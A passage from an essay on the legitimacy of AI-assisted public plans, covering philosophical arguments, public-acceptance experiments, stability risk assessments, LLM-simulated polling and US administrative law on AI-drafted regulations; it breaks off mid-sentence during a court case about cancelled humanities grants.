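| Parliament approves the plan without hearing the villagers | Depends on the results | Depends on whether experts approved | Justified | Not justified |
| City and village agree on a plan, but parliament rejects it | Depends on the results | Depends on whether experts approved | Not justified | Justified |

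Danaher prefers a mixed view, in which both the results and the procedure matter. For a plan like this one, the best mixture probably leaves the final decision to an elected body, because voters can remove its members and it can openly weigh homes against lives. But a majority vote gives 600 people very little protection, so the law should guarantee them a hearing, a published answer to their objections and compensation on terms fixed in advance.

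### Is a signature enough if the official can't explain the plan?

Suppose the minister signs the plan, and a villager asks why her village has to go instead of the one downstream. The minister replies that the program found this plan best.

Danaher's argument about "algocracy" concerns situations like this. He uses the word for a system in which computer programs organise public decisions and limit how people can take part in them. His argument has three steps:

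1. A legitimate way of making decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on these systems reduces people's ability to do either.
3. The reliance is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses, where a program assigns each item to any shelf with space. Workers understand that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the program's directions. Danaher fears that governments could gradually reach the same position, with a good reason for each new system. He thinks people must be able to examine the factors behind a system's results, even if they know the results are usually good.

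He doubts that human review would solve the problem. Some systems are too complex for anyone to explain. Ordinary citizens and the courts that hear their appeals would need specialists to explain the rest, and would probably lack the confidence to challenge those explanations fully. The specialists would then hold the real power, which brings back rule by experts.

Lazar imagines a person who follows a horoscope in every decision and, by luck, does well. He argues that this person has less control over their own life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why. He thinks a community likewise loses some control over its common life when it relies on a program it can't understand.

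One reply is that officials have always signed things they could not check. A minister who approves a bridge does not verify the stress calculations, and flood agencies used computer models long before modern AI. Cohen and colleagues also note that technical language shut many people out of regulation before automated systems arrived. Some philosophers argue that human experts can't reliably explain their own decisions either, since people often invent their reasons afterwards.

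Danaher accepts that governments already defer to experts, but calls it a compromise that people should overcome if they can. He adds that large data systems may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. But he doesn't show that relying on a program is worse in kind than relying on an engineer.

Lazar argues that officials can explain a decision without revealing what anyone was thinking. They can say what procedure they followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated similar cases alike and who had the authority to decide. He would ask for the same explanation of decisions made with a program. It has to let a reasonably competent citizen judge whether officials used their power properly, which doesn't require every technical detail.

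By that standard the minister's reply fails, but she could give a better one without learning how the program works. She would need answers to questions such as these:

- Who told the program to minimise deaths, and who decided how much a lost home should count?
- Where did the estimates of future water levels come from?
- Would the program still give up this village if the estimates changed slightly?
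- Was there a plan almost as good that would have spared it?

The last two questions follow Lazar's demand that decisions be robust. Suppose giving up the downstream village instead would lead to 20.1 expected deaths, compared with 20. No flood forecast is accurate enough to make that difference meaningful, so the program's ranking would be a poor reason for choosing between the villages. The minister would need another reason.

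Danaher's argument also applies less to some planning systems than to others. Reviewers can check an optimisation program's plan without following the program's search. They can recalculate the plan's score, confirm that it breaks no constraint and compare it with a rival plan. A learned model that forecasts the deaths is harder to check. A language model that drafts the plan may be harder still, because its stated reasons may not be what produced the plan.

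Explanations matter most when a decision is wrong. Lazar describes Australia's "Robodebt" system, which sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits. The program averaged people's incomes, which it should not have done. The rule was simple enough for any official to understand, but it took a lawsuit to bring it into the open.

The reply about experts therefore shows that officials don't need to understand every calculation. But they must be able to explain what the plan is for, what it is based on and why one village bears the loss. If an official who can't explain these things signs the plan, the villagers know whom to blame but have no reason to think that anyone weighed their loss.

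### What people accept

Most people will never read a plan's documentation, so their view of its legitimacy depends partly on who appears to have made it. In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich (2020) tested this in Germany in April 2019, several years before today's AI systems. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed answers from 572 volunteers in an online panel.

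All participants read about the EU's annual budget, which was about €160 billion at the time, and saw the same chart of how the money would be divided. Only the description of who decides the budget varied between the three groups. The first group (182 people) read that EU politicians decide, as they do now. The second (204 people) read about a possible system in which AI decides alone. The third (186 people) read that AI would suggest the budget and politicians would then pass it.

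Participants rated how much citizens could influence the decision (input legitimacy) and whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate (throughput legitimacy). For output legitimacy, they rated whether the process would achieve the budget's goals and whether they accepted the decision. The table shows average scores out of 5 for the goals and, in the other rows, differences from the group that read about politicians alone.

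| Measure | Politicians alone | AI suggests, politicians pass | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence | 0 | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the process | 0 | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Achieving the goals | 3.37 | 3.29 | 3.15 |
| Acceptance of the decision | 0 | +0.03 | −0.35 |

The existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone, scored highest on citizens' influence but averaged only 1.90 out of 5. On process and results, the shared arrangement scored about as well as politicians alone, with no statistically significant difference. AI alone scored lowest on every measure. On achieving the goals, it scored significantly lower than politicians alone, but its difference from the shared arrangement was not significant.

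The differences were modest, and the volunteers were not typical of Germans, since 59% had a higher education. They were also judging a budget for a continent, which probably felt more remote than a plan to flood their own village would.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave people in Britain descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, run either by people or with AI. When a description stressed that AI made the service more efficient, trust in government rose, but participants felt that citizens had less control. Trust and the sense of control both fell sharply when descriptions stressed that people could not understand the AI's decisions, challenge them or easily return to the old system.

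These were routine services, not whole plans, but the result suggests that early approval may not last. An agency could advertise the savings from its new flood program, publish a favourable poll, and then lose that support when villagers discover that they can't challenge the outcome. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success".

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy issues, and a display showed these beside the predicted support for each policy. Using the display increased perceived legitimacy, trust and understanding of other people's views.

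Such a display might help because a villager who hears from a family that nearly drowned in the city may see the flood plan as more than a way to save money. But the same stories might also make her accept a plan based on a faulty forecast. The experiment measured how people felt about decisions, which can't show whether the decisions were right.

### Why approval is not proof

Starke and Lünich's budget was identical in all three groups, but people accepted it more readily when politicians had a part in it. This reaction was reasonable, since Starke and Lünich suggest that people value politicians' ability to change or overrule what the AI proposes. But the results did not depend on whether the politicians would use that ability, so an agency could gain much of the same public approval by having a minister sign whatever the program produces.

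In the estuary case, that minister's signature might turn a narrow majority against the plan into a narrow majority for it, because people would believe the plan had been checked when it had not. The expected deaths would still be 20, the village would still disappear, and any error in the forecast would remain.

Low approval doesn't prove that a plan is illegitimate, because its opponents may have misunderstood it or may be losing an unfair advantage. Approval also depends on who is asked. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2020 global survey in which 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. The people most likely to commission a plan may therefore overestimate how welcome it will be to the people who have to live with it.

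The same review reports evidence that more human involvement and better ways to appeal could improve people's views of AI in government. An agency that adds human involvement should check that it is real. Counting how often the minister refuses a plan is a start, but a record without refusals could also mean that the plans were good. A better test would be to give the minister's office, without warning, an old plan with a known serious fault and see whether the minister signs it.

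## Can a loss of legitimacy be predicted before a plan is published?

An agency may wonder whether its plan will be unpopular, meet resistance or be judged improper. A plan is unpopular if most people dislike it. It meets resistance if people petition, strike, sue or refuse to comply. It is judged improper if a court or the public finds that the agency lacked the power to make it, skipped a required step or can't justify its choices.

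A plan can meet public opposition, noncompliance or defeat in court without meeting the other two. Drivers may dislike a rise in parking charges and still pay them, and a court may strike down a popular plan because the office that issued it had no authority to do so. Boston's school timetable met fierce resistance even though it served aims that families had helped to set.

A poll can measure a plan's popularity, but to predict resistance, an agency has to know how much people stand to lose and what they can do about it. Lawyers can check the agency's powers and procedures without consulting the public, but the public may disagree with their conclusion. In *社会稳定风险评估的法治批判与转型*, a legal critique of China's system for predicting unrest, Lin Hongchao (2019) points out that most people don't know the relevant law and often misjudge whether a project is lawful, but their belief about its legality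 still affects whether they accept it.

### Why average approval is a poor guide to resistance

A hypothetical city of 100,000 people redraws its bus network. Faster main routes save many riders a little time, but the buses to a hillside district stop running.

| Group | People | Weekly change for each person | Weekly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders on the main routes | 30,000 | 40 minutes saved | 20,000 hours saved |
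| Hillside riders with a car | 1,400 | 2 hours lost | 2,800 hours lost |
| Hillside riders without a car | 600 | 8 hours lost | 4,800 hours lost |
| Everyone else | 68,000 | None | None |

The plan saves residents 12,400 hours a week, an average of about seven minutes each. If people judge it by their own travel time, 94% of those with a view support it. But few of them will attend an evening council meeting to defend a saving of 40 minutes a week. If one in ten hillside riders attends, the council will face 200 opponents and almost no supporters.

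A larger poll would not solve this, because it would still count a mildly pleased commuter the same as someone who could no longer get to work. Asking people how much they would gain or lose is better, but a random sample of 1,000 residents would include only about six hillside riders without a car.

Research on Chinese engineering projects, which Lin cites, found that people's acceptance depended most on the risks and benefits they saw for themselves, then on effects on their area, and least on effects on the country. Zhang Hongxian (2018), writing about compulsory land purchase, attributes about half of China's "mass incidents" (the official term for group protests and unrest) to land disputes. Such projects may benefit a whole city, but the households that lose their land bear much of the burden.

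### Finding the likely opponents

The bus example uses a distribution table, which lists who gains and who loses. To make one, planners divide the population into groups and estimate the change for an average member of each. They then split any group whose members differ in how well they can adapt. In the example, a single row for all 2,000 hillside riders would have shown an average loss of 3.8 hours and hidden the fact that some of them lose eight hours.

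A stakeholder map adds information about what each group wants and what it could do. Planners list everyone the plan affects and everyone who can affect it, so the bus drivers' union is included even if its members never ride the hillside routes. For each group, they record the size of the loss, whether its members know one another, and whether they can strike, sue or win over a councillor. Planners then check these guesses by interviewing a few members.

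Planners often draw the map as a grid of stake against influence and concentrate on groups that score high on both. This helps to predict resistance, but it can hide the worst harm. Hillside riders without a car would lose the most, but they may be old or ill and have no organisation, so they would cause the council little trouble. An agency that cares about more than avoiding protest should assess the size of each group's loss separately from its power.

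Social impact assessment, which Western countries developed in the 1960s, considers a plan's wider effects. According to Lin, American guidelines from 1994 cover changes in population, community institutions, political and social resources, families and local services. Their first principle is to identify everyone who might be affected and involve them in the assessment. The method depends on the assessor's honesty. Lin reports that some Chinese assessments became lists of a project's benefits, sometimes exaggerated or invented, to help it win approval.

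A trial run lets people judge a plan from experience. Stockholm tried a congestion charge for about seven months in 2006 before holding a referendum. Many residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but a narrow majority in the city voted to keep it. A forecast based on opinion before the trial would have underestimated support. Trials suit plans that an agency can reverse, such as charges and bus routes, but not irreversible ones, such as demolishing a village. They also have to last long enough for the harm to appear.

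### China's stability assessments

China has made predicting resistance a formal step in government. In 2005, after an incident over the restructuring of a cotton mill, the city of Suining in Sichuan began requiring a "social stability risk assessment" for major construction projects. The central authorities issued national guidance in January 2012. That August the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's planning ministry, made the assessment a condition for approving major investment projects.

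The State Council's *重大行政决策程序暂行条例* (2019), a regulation on major administrative decisions, extended the legal basis to public policies, development plans and construction projects of governments at county level and above. These governments must assess a draft if it could harm social stability or public safety. Local rules can be more specific. Chongqing's development and reform commission requires an assessment if, for example, a project takes more than 35 hectares of farmland or resettles more than 500 people.

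Under the 2012 rules, the developer consults local people, lists what could cause conflict, estimates how likely and how serious each risk is, and proposes remedies. An assessor chosen by the local government then checks this analysis, using methods such as questionnaires, visits and hearings. Assessments usually cover whether the project is lawful, reasonable and feasible, and whether the authorities can control the risk. For land purchases, the criteria from Shanghai's planning and natural resources bureau (2022) include whether compensation will be paid in full and on time, and whether people who lose their land will get training and social security.

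The assessor gives the project one of three ratings.

| Rating | Expected reaction | What the planning ministry does |
|---|---|---|
| High | Most people object, feelings are especially strong, and large protests are possible | Refuses approval |
| Medium | Some people object strongly, and conflict is possible | Refuses approval |
| Low | Most people support the project, and officials can settle the objections of a few | May approve it if reliable safeguards are in place |

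The 2019 regulation is more flexible, because authorities who consider the risk uncontrollable can change the draft until they consider it controllable and then go ahead. A draft standard for Shaanxi province would require a new assessment if officials have not carried out a decision within a year and the risk has since risen sharply, according to the Shaanxi party committee's drafting notes (2026).

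Lin mainly criticizes the system for measuring how much trouble people could cause and neglecting whether they are right. A lawful project for the public good can fail because residents threaten a protest, and once residents know this, they have a reason to make the threat. Conversely, people who will lose a great deal but are too few or too frightened to protest may get a "low" rating and no help.

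Many local governments also treat the assessment as a formality. Some engineering consultancies work out the likely conflicts at their desks, with little or no public involvement. Some officials instead use a high rating as an excuse to avoid a difficult duty. Zhong and Zhang (2023) find that assessments nationwide are still not professional enough and call for better supervision of the outside firms that do them.

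Lin would nonetheless keep the assessments and turn them into a form of participation. He describes a waste incinerator in Zhejiang whose assessors worked in stages and dealt with objections before moving to the next stage. Officials met five conditions set by the "conditional supporters", who made up more than 70%, and responded to 41 suggestions. He wants assessment to begin while a project is still an idea, and he would let officials depart from the rating if they give public reasons. This is a single success story told by an engineer at a planning institute, but it suggests the assessment was most useful when officials treated its findings as problems to fix.

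### Asking a language model how people would react

Interviews and hearings take weeks, so researchers are testing a faster method. They give a language model a profile of a person, such as a 58-year-old cleaner who lives alone and takes the bus to work. They describe the plan and ask the model to answer as that person would, usually with a rating and a reason. They repeat this for thousands of profiles that together match the population to get a simulated opinion poll.

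Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, compared such simulations with 1,052 real Americans. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and opinions. Participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, then did so again two weeks later. The researchers later updated the work with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the share of survey answers that each method predicted correctly.

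| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People are not perfectly consistent, so the last row is a more realistic target than 100%. The richest profiles scored 72.8%, which is about 92% of people's own consistency (79.5%). The widely quoted figure of 85% comes from an earlier version that used interviews. Profiles built from demographic details, which are all that most agencies have, did barely better than assuming everyone would give the most common answer.

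Participants also played five economic games for real money. Even with the most detailed profiles, the model predicted their choices no better than the average choice for each game did. Joining a strike or a lawsuit also requires people to give something up, so a model that predicts their poll answers may not predict how much they would give up to resist a plan.

### Too little disagreement

The simulated people's answers also varied less than real people's. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70% of the real value with demographic profiles and 87% with the richest profiles.

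This makes rare, strong opposition look much rarer. Suppose that opinions of a plan in a city of 100,000 follow a bell curve, and that people more than two standard deviations below the average are angry enough to fight it. There are about 2,300 of them. If the simulated spread is only 70% of the real one, the same level of anger lies

2 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 2.9

standard deviations below the average, and the simulation shows about 210 such people. At 87% it shows about 1,100. The average opinion is exactly right in both cases, so a check against the average in a real poll would not reveal the problem.

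The simulations also tied people's attitudes too closely to their political ideology. In Park and colleagues' data, the average correlation between the two was 0.26 for real people, but 0.57 for simulated people based on demographic profiles and 0.38 for those based on the richest profiles. A simulated city is therefore likely to leave out a conservative who likes buses or an environmentalist who fights a wind farm, and local disputes often bring such people together.

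### Predicting experiments and new surveys

Models do better at predicting which of several messages will change people's minds most. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answer as people in each version of an experiment would. The correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the model's training data.

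The later published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, adds that the model consistently overestimated the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says it overestimated them by about a factor of two. An agency could therefore use such a model to choose the clearer of two leaflets, but should not trust its estimate of how many people the leaflet would win over. Correlations were also lower in a second set of 15 very large studies.

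*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a method for predicting the results of experiments on behaviour outside surveys. The method was correct in 78% of 276 cases, but it was less accurate in those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas, which are common subjects of disputes over public plans.

A fairer test is to make the prediction before anyone has answered. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) did this for 22 questions. The simulated respondents ranked the questions fairly well by average answer (a correlation of 0.71), but much worse by how much people would disagree (0.31). The second correlation missed the target the researchers had set in advance.

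The simulations were also wrong about some groups. They predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for a shorter time than white respondents, but the real difference was small and in the opposite direction. The researchers suggest that access to air conditioning may explain this. Planners also miss practical details of this sort, so a simulation may miss the same things they do.

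Simpler statistical methods can perform nearly as well as AI models. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a specially trained model got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a conventional statistical model based on demographics. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which a statistical method with no language model matched the best simulated respondents. An agency with good survey data should try the conventional method first, because its staff can check how that method works.

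### Simulated residents and a real policy

*Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) tested Canada's national AI strategy on simulated respondents. The Canadian government published the strategy in June 2026, and its promises included free AI training for everyone. The researchers took 3,200 profiles from an international survey of adult skills and had GPT-5-mini rate 20 of the strategy's policies from each person's point of view.

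Almost all support ratings (99.5%) were in the upper half of the scale, but only 56.4% of ratings for direct personal benefit were. Among the 48 profiles of people who had never used a digital device, the figures were 90.4% for support and 12.3% for benefit. Part of the gap is harmless, since people can support a programme for students without being students.

The support ratings are nearly useless for predicting rejection. All 20 policies got more than 95%, so the simulation could hardly have identified one that was likely to be rejected. Real critics had already complained that the government introduced the strategy without public debate. Das and colleagues did not compare the ratings with those of real Canadians, and they say their results do not estimate public opinion.

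The written reasons were more useful. The researchers paired simulated people who had given a policy opposing ratings and had them discuss it. One conversation included a concern that a payment for attending training could reduce a person's social assistance, and a proposal for a written check of eligibility beforehand. An official can look up whether the benefit rules would have that effect. Other simulated people asked for paper forms, telephone lines and help with childcare. But the conversations were poor at showing conflict. In 91.6% of them, the second speaker began by agreeing, despite the opposing ratings.

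*AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) proposes making people's preferences a permanent part of regulatory software, though nobody has built such a system. Each group affected by a rule would have its own AI model, which would learn the group's preferences from what its members entered in an app. The system would combine the groups' preferences by a published method, recommend a rule to the regulator, and flag the rule for review if the facts or the public's values changed.

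The method of combining votes raises the same dispute over weights as the flood plan did. In an example from Hofweber and colleagues, a simple majority vote could put all of a region's polluting power plants in one neighbourhood, while weighting votes by how badly each person would suffer might prevent this. People who never opened the app would also depend on others in their group to describe their losses. The proposal makes these choices visible, but people could still dispute them.

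### What a warning is worth

Suppose that 10% of an agency's plans would meet serious rejection. A test, whether a simulation or an expert assessment, catches 70% of those plans but also raises a false alarm for 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 plans, the results would be:

| | Would be rejected | Would be accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| No warning | 30 | 720 | 750 |
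| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of 250 warnings, 70 are correct, or 28%. Most are false because acceptable plans are nine times as common as plans that would be rejected, so even a modest error rate among acceptable plans produces many false alarms. If only 2% of plans would be rejected, less than 7% of the same test's warnings would be correct.

The test is still informative, since a warning raises the chance of rejection from 10% to 28% and a clear result lowers it to 4%. But if every warning stopped a plan, as a medium or high rating does under China's 2012 rules, the agency would block 180 acceptable plans along with the 70 that would be rejected. A clear result isn't a reason to cancel a consultation either, because 30 of the plans that would be rejected pass the test.

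A warning should lead to a closer look that is cheap enough to be wasted in most cases. For the bus network, staff would identify the group that produced the warning, phone some of its members and check what they say. If the problem is real, the planners can add a constraint, such as one bus an hour to the hillside, before the council votes. If such checks rescued half of the 70 plans, the agency would prevent 35 rejections with 250 checks. The checks would pay for themselves if a rejection cost at least about seven times as much as a check.

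The 70% and 20% are invented, and none of the studies described here measured such rates for public plans. They would be hard to measure, because an agency that heeds a warning and changes its plan never learns whether the original would have failed. Testing a model on old disputes has a different problem. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023), an early attempt to simulate a public crisis with language models, warned that simulated people may just repeat real events from the model's training data. A model that "predicts" the Boston protests was probably trained on accounts of them. The best test would be to record predictions for many new plans, leave some of the plans unchanged for ordinary reasons, and compare the predictions with what happened.

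### Could prediction replace participation?

Officials under pressure might accept a simulated poll as a substitute for a citizens' assembly, because it costs far less and spares them from facing angry residents. Bickley reports that supporters already see uses for simulated polls in public consultation. Even a more accurate poll would not justify the substitution, because people who will lose their bus service or their home would still have a claim to be heard, and a simulation can't consent on their behalf.

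Officials could also use predictions to get round opposition. An agency could test 50 announcements on simulated hillside residents and publish the one that angers them least, without restoring any buses. Models seem to be better at ranking messages than at finding hidden hardship, so they are well suited to this use. Stakeholder maps carry the same risk, since officials could use a list of the people most able to organise a protest to choose whom to buy off or intimidate. Lin cites research in which Chinese officials used stability assessments to promote land purchases to the people who would lose their land. He sees some value in that as communication, but only if officials also answer objections.

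An agency can use predictions to decide whom to consult. A distribution table can help it identify people whom open meetings tend to miss, such as the 600 hillside riders without a car, and a simulation can help it choose questions to ask them, such as how they get to hospital. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* similarly recommends using models' predictions alongside human answers.

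The reply is convincing only if the agency contacts those people while it can still change the plan. It could publish the forecast with the draft and the record of consultation that Goodwin proposes. Residents could then see whether the agency responded to a warning about the hillside by providing a bus or only by improving its leaflet.

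## What review does the law require?

An agency can choose to contact people likely to oppose its plan, but the law may also require it to. Most laws written specifically for AI protect individuals, such as loan applicants or asylum seekers, when a machine helps decide their cases. The legal requirements for reviewing whole plans therefore come mainly from older laws about how public bodies make decisions and protect the environment.

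In the United States and Europe, the review a plan needs generally depends on who issues it and what it concerns, with a few exceptions. A flood defence plan may need months of public review, while a change to school hours may need much less. The older laws rarely distinguish between a plan written by staff and one produced by a program.

### Notice, comment and the duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how federal agencies make binding rules. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, describes the usual process, which lawyers call notice-and-comment. The agency publishes and explains a proposal, and anyone may comment on it. Some proposals attract hundreds of thousands of comments or more. The agency then issues a final rule with a detailed legal and policy justification,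 often hundreds of pages long.

People harmed by the rule can challenge it in court, and judges must set it aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on what that means is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Transportation Department had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Its road safety agency dropped the requirement in 1981 because manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts that owners could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency, partly because it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

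Under *State Farm*, a rule is arbitrary if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence
- reached a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expert judgement

The second error resembles Boston's, where the timetable did not account for childcare costs. A federal agency that ignored such costs after parents raised them in comments would risk losing in court. But the APA does not apply to city schools, so Boston's parents would have had to rely on state and local law.

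*State Farm* also established that an agency needs good reasons to repeal a rule, just as it does to make one. An agency that follows a program's recommendation to abolish thousands of regulations must therefore still explain each repeal.

The APA has large gaps even for federal plans. Its notice-and-comment requirement does not apply to grants, loans, benefits or contracts, so an agency can often redistribute money without consulting the public. Agencies may also skip notice and comment when they have "good cause". In April 2025, President Trump told them to use that exception to repeal regulations they considered unlawful.

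Environmental law requires some reviews that other laws don't. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major actions that would significantly affect the environment and to compare alternatives, but agencies don't have to choose the least harmful one. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what these studies cover.

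### Drafting federal rules in minutes

In July 2025, the *Washington Post* obtained a proposal from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Trump created that January. DOGE proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The software would do research, write the documents and analyse public comments, saving "93% of Man Hours".

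*Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* (Ascher and Lewis) reports that the proposal allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 3,000 words in 12 minutes, with no time left to check a source. At 0.01 seconds each, 100,000 comments would take less than 17 minutes, which makes sense only if staff read almost none of them.

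In January 2026, ProPublica reported a similar plan at the Transportation Department, which would draft rules with Google's language model Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, reportedly said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, then send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews important rules. At a demonstration in December, the presenter had told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations.

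There is a serious case for speed, because complex rules can take years to write and people may die in rail accidents while officials draft a rule that would prevent them. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, proponents also expect AI to strengthen agencies' technical capacity and make public participation easier. A small office that can't analyse a huge set of accident records by hand might do so with a machine-learning tool and write a better rule.

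The department's own argument relied much more on volume. According to meeting notes seen by ProPublica, Zerzan said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, and added, "We're flooding the zone." The presenter reportedly dismissed most of the explanatory text in the department's rules as "word salad". But that text contains the reasons judges examine under *State Farm*.

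Staff objected that writing rules takes knowledge of the subject, earlier regulations and court decisions. In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would become law. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to giving the job to "a high school intern". The department also had fewer people to check the drafts because it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

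The 30-day target would shorten the stage at which officials identify the problem and the evidence they have. Consultation and OIRA's review would still follow, and each can take a month or more. If the draft relies on a factual error, the department may spend more time correcting it or defending it in court than it saved by drafting quickly. The case for using AI is therefore strongest for work that staff can check easily, such as finding every regulation that cites a repealed law.

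### What agencies have done since

When Ascher and Lewis wrote in early 2026, the wave of repeals that DOGE envisioned had not reached OIRA. A Transportation Department staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule. The rule was still unpublished. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

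Agencies have gone ahead with narrower uses. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a digest of a Bloomberg report from August, describes two. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a language model to judge whether each comment supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their tone. These systems could miss a fact that appears in only one comment, as could the British government's Consult tool.

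*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury Department has reported a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the documents. The Center for Progressive Reform describes how the housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau use another tool, SweetREX. It warns that the law requiring agencies to make rules transparently conflicts with the purchasing rules they often use to buy AI systems from private contractors, because those rules are designed for quick commercial deals.

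Another piece in Notice & Comment argues that an agency generally can't buy a language model under the standard rules for commercial products and also comply with the APA. Those rules are poorly suited to making a supplier disclose its training data or audit logs, which the agency might need to explain its decision. This probably goes too far, because an agency that uses a model to find relevant studies, then reads and cites them itself, can explain its rule without knowing how the model was trained. The argument is much stronger when the model's judgement is the evidence, as when it scores 50,000 comments and nobody checks a sample.

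It remains unclear whether any agency has issued a final rule whose reasoning came mainly from a language model. Ascher urges people who comment on the Transportation Department's rules to ask whether it used AI. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) reports growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

### Must a person do the reasoning?

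The APA doesn't mention AI or expressly require rules to be written by a person. Ascher and Lewis, lawyers at the group Governing for Impact, argue that it nevertheless requires "substantive human involvement". They derive this from four duties that agencies already have.

The first legal requirement is that agencies explain their methods. Courts have long required agencies that rely on a mathematical model to explain the model's assumptions and defend them if challenged. Ascher and Lewis conclude that an agency using a language model must explain why it chose that model, what instructions it gave, how it checked the results and why it considers them reliable.

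The second requirement is to deliberate. Agencies must consider the relevant material before acting, and they must give their real reasons. In 2019, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Supreme Court rejected as contrived the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. In Ascher and Lewis's view, an official who approves a program's choice after 12 minutes has not deliberated, and the reasons the program gives may not be the real reasons for its choice.

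The third duty is to consider public comments. A federal appeals court has said that an agency may breach this duty if it relies on "severely skewed" staff summaries. A language model's summary could be skewed in the same way, and nobody would notice if the agency approved it without checking it.

The fourth is to keep an open mind. Courts can disqualify an official who has clearly made an unalterable decision in advance. Ascher and Lewis suggest that a model instructed to defend a repeal might be unable to accept a good objection to it.

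The argument from the duty to explain methods extends existing law the least, because a language model is easy to compare with other models that agencies have had to defend. The open-mind argument is the weakest. Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which anyone has met that standard, and an official whose program tends to stick to the same answer can still change the instructions or ignore the result.

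The dispute over deliberation matters most for review. Agency heads already sign long rules that their staff wrote, and courts usually presume officials did their job properly. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said judges should not probe how an official reached a decision. A defender of AI could ask why a minister or agency head may rely on a draft by 30 civil servants but not on a well-reasoned draft by Gemini.

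Civil servants arguably differ from an AI because they deliberate and can be questioned, disciplined or asked for a second opinion. A court may not find that difference decisive if the published reasons for a rule are good. Someone challenging an AI-written rule would probably have a better chance arguing that it overlooked an important problem than objecting that its author wasn't human.

Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional, and Ascher describes the arguments against rubber-stamping as "untested". They concede that the extreme case may be unrealistic. DOGE's own former general counsel has written that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using AI. The Environmental Protection Agency says that people still supervise its handling of comments. Ascher and Lewis leave open whether it is enough for staff to rewrite half of a draft or check one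 comment in ten.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A federal court considered a closely related question in May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026). The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is an agency that funds history, literature and other scholarship. In April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. The court's opinion describes in detail how officials chose which grants to cancel.

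NEH staff first rated grants by how closely they seemed to relate to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology", which presidential orders had told agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two DOGE employees in their twenties with no experience managing grants, then took over.

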